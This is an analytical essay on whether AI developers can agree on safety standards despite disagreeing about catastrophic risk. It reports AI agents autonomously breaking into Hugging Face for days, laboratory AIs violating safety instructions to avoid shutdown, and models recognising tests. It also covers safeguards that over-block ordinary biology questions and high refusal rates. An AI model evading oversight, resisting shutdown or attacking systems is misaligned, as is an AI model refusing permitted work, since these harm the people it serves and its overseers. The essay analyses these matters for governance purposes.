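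For models past its lower threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous biology, and exempts some trusted users who need the information. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system the company built to attack its own classifiers. Anthropic compared this system with the bounty programmes it ran between April and September 2026. In October it announced that, by its own assessment, the system had met the company's goal of at least matching all the participants combined.

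Meta's policy also calls for safeguards on released models and protection for their weights, and it sets conditions for stopping a release or further development. Meta and Anthropic therefore follow nearly the same procedure until they decide how to release a model. They differ on release because they disagree about open weights, and classifiers like Anthropic's cannot protect a model that users run themselves. But both companies can test for biological misuse without settling whether AI might develop aims of its own.

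### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on the reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called arrangements like this one "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular decision although they disagree about the principle behind it, or have never settled on one. Two neighbours can both support a speed limit outside a school, one to protect the children and the other to reduce noise. If they first had to agree on the purpose of traffic law, they might never agree on the limit. Similarly, some DNA suppliers screen orders to prevent a pandemic and others to avoid a lawsuit.

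Developers can agree on safeguards against misuse because the attackers are human. They don't need to share a theory about machines' goals to believe that some terrorists want better weapons. They can also copy established practices. Software companies have long paid outsiders to find flaws in their products, and banks already monitor customers for unusual behavior. Developers can agree that these methods make sense even if they disagree about how much to spend on them.

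Governments also demand safeguards, and their demands grew out of the companies' own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what would count as one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A company covered by the law would have to write a document of this kind even if it found talk of catastrophe absurd.

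Customers have their own reasons to want safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of a developer's customers could be victims of these attacks. Some misuse of AI also begins when someone steals a business customer's login details, and a developer can hardly detect this without watching for unusual activity.

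Yet the same customers may not want a developer to keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise the company reached with more than 100 of them, in which the records needed to detect misuse stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use two of its most capable models without any data retention. The company accepted weaker detection for a while to keep its customers, so commercial demand can limit a safeguard as well as support it.

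The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a place to compare practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Stelling and colleagues cite the Forum's 2024 analysis of what safety frameworks have in common. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities in their models. The risk of misuse gives competitors a good reason to share, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and the bad publicity would hurt both. However, the Forum cannot make a member adopt a particular threshold.

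### The cryptography statement

Anthropic and OpenAI worked together most visibly on 5 December 2026, when they disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

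The two companies described almost the same response. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

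ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that three days earlier Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle had joined the two companies that found the weaknesses in backing the government's advice to change encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Any company with secrets to protect could back this advice, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

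In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the government's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies might have done less if left alone, which weakens the episode as evidence of voluntary cooperation. They also did not agree to slow down, and they argued in their statement that holding back legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies could restrict their findings while continuing the research that produced them.

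### Where similar wording hides different thresholds

Sunstein also described the reverse problem, in which people endorse an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Safety frameworks contain many such principles. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known weapon. Microsoft would call much the same person "medium-skilled" and also rates such help as high. It reserves "critical" for models that make it much easier for low-skilled people to develop and use a known weapon, or that help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. Amazon uses "critical" as the name of the threshold itself. Two companies could therefore both announce that a model was below the critical level and mean different things.

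The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines:

uplift = attacker's chance of success with the model ÷ chance of success with the baseline

In 2025, OpenAI measured the risk a model adds against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher biological threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which a company could read as a comparison with everything already on the market. Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon is 1% with the tools of 2021, 4% with the AI of 2023, 8% with rivals' current models and 10% with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance by 10 compared with the 2021 tools, by 2.5 compared with the 2023 AI and by 1.25 compared with rivals' current models. All three companies could test the new model honestly, and one might find a serious danger where another found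 almost none.

Stelling and colleagues found a related weakness in every framework they examined. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because the policies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Regulators also have trouble comparing companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It adds that companies pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users more access than the public. Anthropic's classifier exemptions are an example. Two companies with equally strict filters could present different risks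 if one exempted many more people from them.

One way around the wording is to put the same questions to every developer's models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, has written 542 biology prompts and sorted them into topics that developers should restrict, topics that only verified researchers should see and topics that should be open to all. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports running the prompts repeatedly on models from ten developers between early October and early November. Most models' results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. This suggests both that its safeguards had been blocking a lot of ordinary biology and that a safeguard can change well after a model's release. Repeated tests would reveal such changes, which would not show up in a safety framework.

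Combining the best parts of the companies' frameworks would produce a stronger policy than any company has now. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Each of those practices is already in at least one competitor's framework, which makes it harder for the other companies to call it impractical.

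### When nobody is misusing the model

Misuse safeguards, such as refusing terrorists' requests and closing customers' accounts, would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face even if they had worked perfectly, because no malicious user directed it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told the company's agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

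Amodei draws the same distinction in his November essay. He writes that whether somebody can misuse a model depends on the safeguards around it and how well its developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on three things that a classifier blocking questions about pathogens doesn't help with: how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can see what it is doing inside, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

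Some safeguards protect against both misaligned models and malicious people. Good security around a model's weights stops a thief from copying them, and may also stop the model from copying itself. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. A company that dismisses the idea that models might scheme might still want those records to catch a spy. Developers could therefore agree on many of the safeguards against misaligned models, even if some see them only as protection against people.

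Cost makes agreement on monitoring harder. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and a company worried only about spies could probably find something cheaper. Since the break-ins of 2026, though, even a developer sceptical about misalignment has a reason to monitor its agents, because it fears lawsuits and angry governments.

Developers are least likely to agree on the need for evidence about a model's aims. Anthropic's policy recommends that, as the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers should gather evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Every developer wants to stop a model from lying to customers, since customers notice and leave. But customers would not notice if a model served them well while tampering with the training of its successor. A developer would have little reason to use researchers'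 time and computing power to look for such tampering unless it thought the danger was real.

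## Can shared scientific assessment bring developers to one view of the hazard?

A developer that doubts its models would tamper with their successors might start checking for tampering if scientists it trusted showed that models do it. Those scientists would have to state what researchers know, how sure they are and which findings would change their view. Companies could then argue about how to respond to the danger rather than whether it exists. The Ozone Trends Panel provided this kind of assessment for CFCs, and DuPont, which had a scientist on the panel, accepted its findings within days.

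A shared assessment can fail to produce agreement even if the science is good. A company may distrust the people who carried it out, or it may accept every finding and still think a catastrophe unlikely because it starts from different assumptions about how the world works. A fairer procedure can reduce the distrust but does little to change those assumptions.

### The International AI Safety Report

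At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a shared assessment of advanced AI. The result was the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, with technical feedback from advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. But the writers had full control of the text, and they recommend no policies.

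Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all took part in the 2026 edition as reviewers, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The published list of reviewers does not include xAI, Mistral or any of the main Chinese developers. China nominated an adviser, and two scientists from Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, but the United States is not listed among the countries that nominated anyone. Anthropic and Meta have therefore both commented on the same assessment, but doing so did not commit either company to its findings.

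On misuse, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons. They could not say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still limits attackers. They also found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg disagree about who would gain more when they argue over open weights, so the report could not settle their dispute.

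Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were getting better at relevant tasks, such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A sceptic such as Arthur Mensch could cite the conclusion about current systems to support his view, and Amodei could cite the improvement.

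The contributors include people who disagree strongly. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for doubting predictions of imminent superintelligence. Where experts differ, the summary usually describes the competing views without saying how many people hold each. For example, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect much lower employment and wages. It gives no probability for loss of control, so readers cannot tell from it whether most contributors would have said 1% or 20%.

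### The United Nations panel and the Singapore Consensus

The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and serve until February 2029. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Two members are American, but all serve in a personal capacity.

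In July 2026 the panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It was less sure about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make them, but the panel considered the extent of the risk poorly understood. Developers nevertheless agree much more in their policies about biological weapons than about misalignment, so their agreement is a poor guide to how much scientists know.

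The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so the panel cannot assess one of Amodei's greatest fears, that an authoritarian government will secretly train a powerful model for its army.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's preliminary report cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main points, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Bengio has also argued publicly that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, so a sceptical company might suspect him of bias, although he needs the agreement of many colleagues who do not share all his views.

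The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities required a narrower kind of agreement. More than 100 researchers, including people from leading American developers and Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April 2025 to identify the most important research on AI safety. They sorted it into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Agreeing on what to study was much easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because people can think a question deserves study while expecting opposite answers. This agreement could still lead to shared facts later if sceptics and worried researchers accept the same experiments as worth running, although the document didn't oblige any company to fund them.

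### Does argument bring people together?

The best direct test of whether argument can close the gap is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For four months, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, discussed threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Critics replied that the participants had not engaged enough or had not heard the strongest case for concern.

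The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to represent each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried participants.

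All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. They then spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, with moderators on most of the calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics also questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

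| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, but this overstates the effect of the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. At the end, the median worried participant still thought a catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the median sceptic did.

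Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well. In a final survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The sceptics stressed that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The worried participants stressed that nobody knows how to align a powerful system and that avoiding catastrophe would depend on many things going right. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without fully appreciating its strength.

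The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the typical sceptic gave a 30% chance and the typical worried participant gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

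### Why the participants expected to keep disagreeing

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would reduce a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

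One reason the figure is so small is mathematical. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

estimate now = P(finding) × estimate with the finding + P(no finding) × estimate without it

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a reassuring finding is 20% likely. That person's estimate would fall to 6.2% with the finding and rise to 29.7% without it. A sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks an alarming finding is 20% likely would rise to 3.4% with it and fall to 0.4% without it. Someone who starts at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting that estimate, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1%.

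The 5% figure is therefore a forecast of how much people will change their minds, averaged over everything they think might happen. Evidence could still move them if something they considered very unlikely happened. Events have already surprised both kinds of forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but several systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's questions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress, so neither group has good reason so far to defer to the other.

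Scientists who run experiments with their opponents seem to make somewhat more progress on their disagreements than the forecasters, who could not test their claims about 2100 by experiment. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said the work had shown when each side's theory holds.

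The collaboration had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and it took place before AI agents broke into real companies. Leaders of AI companies might converge even less because they have fortunes at stake. But they also see firsthand when their models misbehave, and the sceptics in the study were waiting for that kind of evidence.

### Companies testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to establish shared facts on a smaller scale in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its alignment tests, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models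 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

A rival developer has the skill to find faults in a company's models and little reason to hide them. It might exaggerate the faults, but it knows that the other company is examining its models too. The exercise also showed each company that its tests worked on models it had not built, which makes the results easier to compare.

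OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models, so the exchange revealed little about unreleased systems running inside either company. Both companies already took misalignment seriously. An exchange between Anthropic and Meta would be a better test of whether shared results can change a sceptic's mind.

### Can an assessment keep up, and can it see enough?

Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had spent days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI regained control, so the incident did not disprove the finding that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but it made that finding much less reassuring. The UN panel published its preliminary report less than three weeks before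 Hugging Face announced the attack.

More frequent reports would help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that the UN panel's working groups publish a report on each subject, an update six months later and special reports on urgent events. The panel plans short briefs on pressing issues, but its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Faster publication leaves less time for review. But if Amodei is right about how soon a dangerous swarm of agents could appear, a quick report on one incident would be more useful than a careful survey a year later.

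A harder problem is that the companies hold most of the data. The United Nations panel notes that developers largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Letting companies review a draft does not solve this, because a reviewer can correct a mistake without revealing what its own tests found. METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring when it saw examples missing from the public version of a report. An assessment body would need similar access to every major developer, or at least a standard set of results from each.

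A text that many people must accept may also hide dissent. The UN panel's members affirm "broad" agreement and need not endorse every point, but readers cannot tell who objected to what. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. It does this better for economics than for loss of control, giving economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more. For loss of control, it could publish each member's estimate anonymously, with reasons.

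Even a full set of estimates might make people sound surer than they are. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not chance, and that a single probability expresses this badly. Its example is a die with a star on one side, where three other sides might also have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which CSET calls belief, and at most four in six, which it calls plausibility. An assessment could report both figures for a catastrophe. A sceptical developer and a worried one might accept the same range even if their own estimates were at opposite ends of it. But a range from nearly zero to 50% would give neither a reason to act differently.

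### Which findings could change minds?

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or of AI seeking power, while the worried participants cared most about progress in alignment. A single research programme might therefore persuade only one side.

Suppose two developers test a model for dangerous hidden aims. Beforehand, the worried developer thinks there is a 25% chance that the model has such an aim, and the sceptic thinks the chance is 0.1%. Suppose also that 80% of dangerous models would recognise an ordinary test and pass it, while 1% of harmless models would fail it by accident. A disguised test would let only 10% of dangerous models pass. A third test would be as easy to recognise as the ordinary one, but only one harmless model in 10,000 would fail it.

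| Result | Worried developer's new estimate | Sceptic's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the ordinary test | 21% | 0.08% |
| Fails the ordinary test | 87% | 2% |
| Passes the disguised test | 3% | 0.01% |
| Fails the test with few false alarms | Over 99% | 67% |

A pass in the ordinary test hardly reassures the worried developer, because a dangerous model would probably have passed too. To reassure that developer, researchers need tests that models cannot recognise, or ways to look inside a model for aims it does not reveal. The sceptic thinks a failure is much more likely to be an accident than a sign of danger, so researchers need to rule out innocent explanations before it will cause alarm.

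After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment on Claude Mythos 5 that made it less likely that the model's attack was an honest mistake. Meta blamed its own incident on a misconfigured test, but it might take the result more seriously if an independent team repeated the experiment on Meta's model.

Companies would also need to agree beforehand on what a result would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants imagined different events when they read the same question. A worried person who read that an AI had resisted being shut down might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a technicality in a laboratory. If Amodei and Mensch each wrote down in advance how an experiment would change their estimates, neither could easily reinterpret the question after seeing the result.

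## Does disagreement about risk rule out a common standard?

If no experiment settles the argument, developers will have to write a common standard while they still disagree about the danger, or do without one. Such a standard would be one rule, accepted by every major developer, for when a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. The case that disagreement makes this impossible rests on what each company would be willing to pay. A company that weighs costs against benefits should back a safety measure when:

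probability of catastrophe × share of the risk the measure removes × size of the loss > cost of the measure

Suppose two developers both value the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion, and both think a certain measure would halve the risk. If one puts the risk at 10%, it should pay up to $50 billion for the measure. If the other puts it at 0.1%, it should pay no more than $500 million. Their disagreement about the probability alone creates a hundredfold difference in what they should be willing to pay. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with estimates of the risk that were even further apart.

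If every developer must consent, the rule can't cost more than $500 million, and the worried developer will think it far too weak. Offshore drillers had this problem when their association set standards that almost every operator could easily meet.

This arithmetic limits how strict a voluntary standard can be, but developers could still agree on a cheap one. It leaves out the sceptic's other reasons to pay. If the same measure would prevent $2 billion worth of lawsuits, thefts and ordinary break-ins, the sceptic should pay up to $2.5 billion, even if its view of catastrophe stays the same. The arithmetic may also overstate what the worried developer will pay, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If that developer is worth $200 billion and counts only its own losses, the most it would pay falls from $50 billion to $10 billion.

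### Rules that apply only if a test finds danger

Developers could also agree on conditional rules. For example, if a test shows that a model can help a novice make a virus, its developer must hold it back until better safeguards are ready. Suppose the delay would cost $100 million. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of that test result should expect the rule to cost $5 million, and a more confident sceptic should expect it to cost even less. A worried developer who sees a 60% chance expects to pay $60 million, but thinks the protection is worth it. Many companies have accepted rules of this kind when they could write their own. Nine of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared, including Meta's, contain capability thresholds.

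But the price is $5 million only until somebody runs the test. If the result is X, the company owes the full $100 million and has a strong reason to dispute the result or rewrite the rule.

A developer that doubts the danger may have good grounds to dispute a threshold for stricter safeguards, because even a company that fears the danger can struggle to define one. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then decided in 2024 that the level it had chosen did not call for them. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It adjusted the definition of that threshold in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".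 One question was whether the threshold would be met if AI progress held steady but would have slowed without help from AI, and Anthropic decided that it would not.

Developers can also agree on the test and disagree about whether Y is enough. Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project both take the danger very seriously, but Amodei wants to slow frontier development without stopping it. Lifland and his colleagues at the project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with Beijing. Anthropic has stopped listing the exact controls required at each future level of ability, because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, so somebody has to judge that argument.

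The sceptic's last worry is that a narrow rule will set a precedent for broader ones. David Sacks objects to any licensing agency for AI, however narrow. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing such an agency to a DMV, the state office that issues driving licences in the US. He predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same limits. Suppose a sceptical developer expects to pay $5 million under a modest testing rule, and sees a 20% chance that the rule will grow into a regime that costs it another $200 million. The possible expansion then adds $40 million to its expected cost, eight times the cost of the rule itself.

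This fear is reasonable, since supporters of regulation say openly that the rules may have to tighten. Amodei has tried to answer it by proposing to limit the government's power to four named risks, with protections against political favouritism.

### Who signed the European code?

The European Union has come closest to getting rival developers to accept a single document. Thirteen independent experts drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the EU's AI Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply.

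Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and the Commission's list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

The companies' decisions about signing the code don't match their views on catastrophic risk. Mistral's chief executive has said he does not believe in artificial general intelligence, yet the company accepted the same safety chapter as Anthropic. xAI said it "supports AI safety" but called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the law. He did not dispute in that statement that advanced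 AI could be dangerous. xAI and Meta might have had other reasons, but their public objections were about law and copyright.

Signing the code is weak evidence of what a company will do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Enforcement should make the code matter more. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

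For a company with $200 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be $6 billion. If the company saw a 20% chance of that fine for ignoring a rule, its expected loss would be $1.2 billion, more than twice what the sceptic in the first example would pay to halve the risk of catastrophe. Meta faces the same fines as the signatories, although it has to show compliance in some other way.

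### Three proposals for an overseer

In the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed an institution to set standards for frontier AI.

| Proposal | Model | Who would apply the rules | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10 June | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The government could block or reverse a release |
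| Altman, 1 July | The International Atomic Energy Agency, among others | An international forum led by the United States | Countries and companies would get access to the technology if they followed the rules |
| Hassabis, 14 July | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers | A body that the industry mostly pays for and the federal government oversees | Review would be voluntary at first, then a condition of sale in the United States |

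Amodei wanted compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Hassabis wanted tests for cyber and biological threats, and for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. Developers would hand over each model up to 30 days before release. They would help design the first tests, but the standards body would later write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

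Altman's plan was less specific. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted the forum to guard against "unsafe racing", but how it would enforce its rules was unclear. Checking what a company is training in a data centre is much harder than inspecting a nuclear plant. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer on the condition that the resulting standards were binding and that civil society helped to write them.

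The three plans would also cover different companies. Amodei would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while Hassabis would test any model that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could escape Amodei's rule but not Hassabis's.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* concluded that the three men agreed on outside testing before release and disagreed mainly about whether the government should have the final say. People can disagree about the government's role whatever they think the chance of catastrophe is. Hassabis's proposal also drew support from people with different views of the risk. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as an endorser, and Nadella had said in 2023 that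 he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence. Elon Musk, who gives a probability of extinction, also praised the proposal.

Their praise committed them to little, however, because the plan would begin with voluntary reviews. Certification would also be easier for the leading companies than for start-ups and open-weight developers, so the rest of the industry may not share the leaders' enthusiasm.

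Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him at a high level and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Within three days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). A month later, Sacks was attacking the whole idea of an agency.

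### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, three days after the open letter defending open-weight models, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft and more than 100 other partners, including Amazon, Mistral and Musk's AI company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as founders.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance promised to share open tools for finding software flaws and for controlling AI agents. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the attack on Hugging Face as the reason. Closed AI tools could not distinguish the company's defenders from attackers and blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model from Z.ai on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The alliance asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

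The alliance competes politically with the three chief executives' plans because it gives opponents of restrictions their own safety programme. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports that the alliance began while Washington was debating whether to restrict open-source models. But the alliance has not set a competing standard for what counts as safe enough. Its founding statement calls for "rigorous evaluation" without naming any result that should stop a release. A company can therefore belong to the alliance and accept an outside regulator. Microsoft joined the alliance, signed the European code and supported Hassabis.

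J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, drew the opposite lesson from the attack. In the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, Branch argued that the attack should end the illusion that voluntary schemes can replace government oversight, and called for mandatory testing and regulators who can take dangerous systems off the market.

### Why did companies weaken their promises to pause?

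The companies' own promises to pause are the best test so far of whether conditional rules last, and the result is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some of the four now make restraint depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its earlier policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and GovAI notes that this included a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare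 for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

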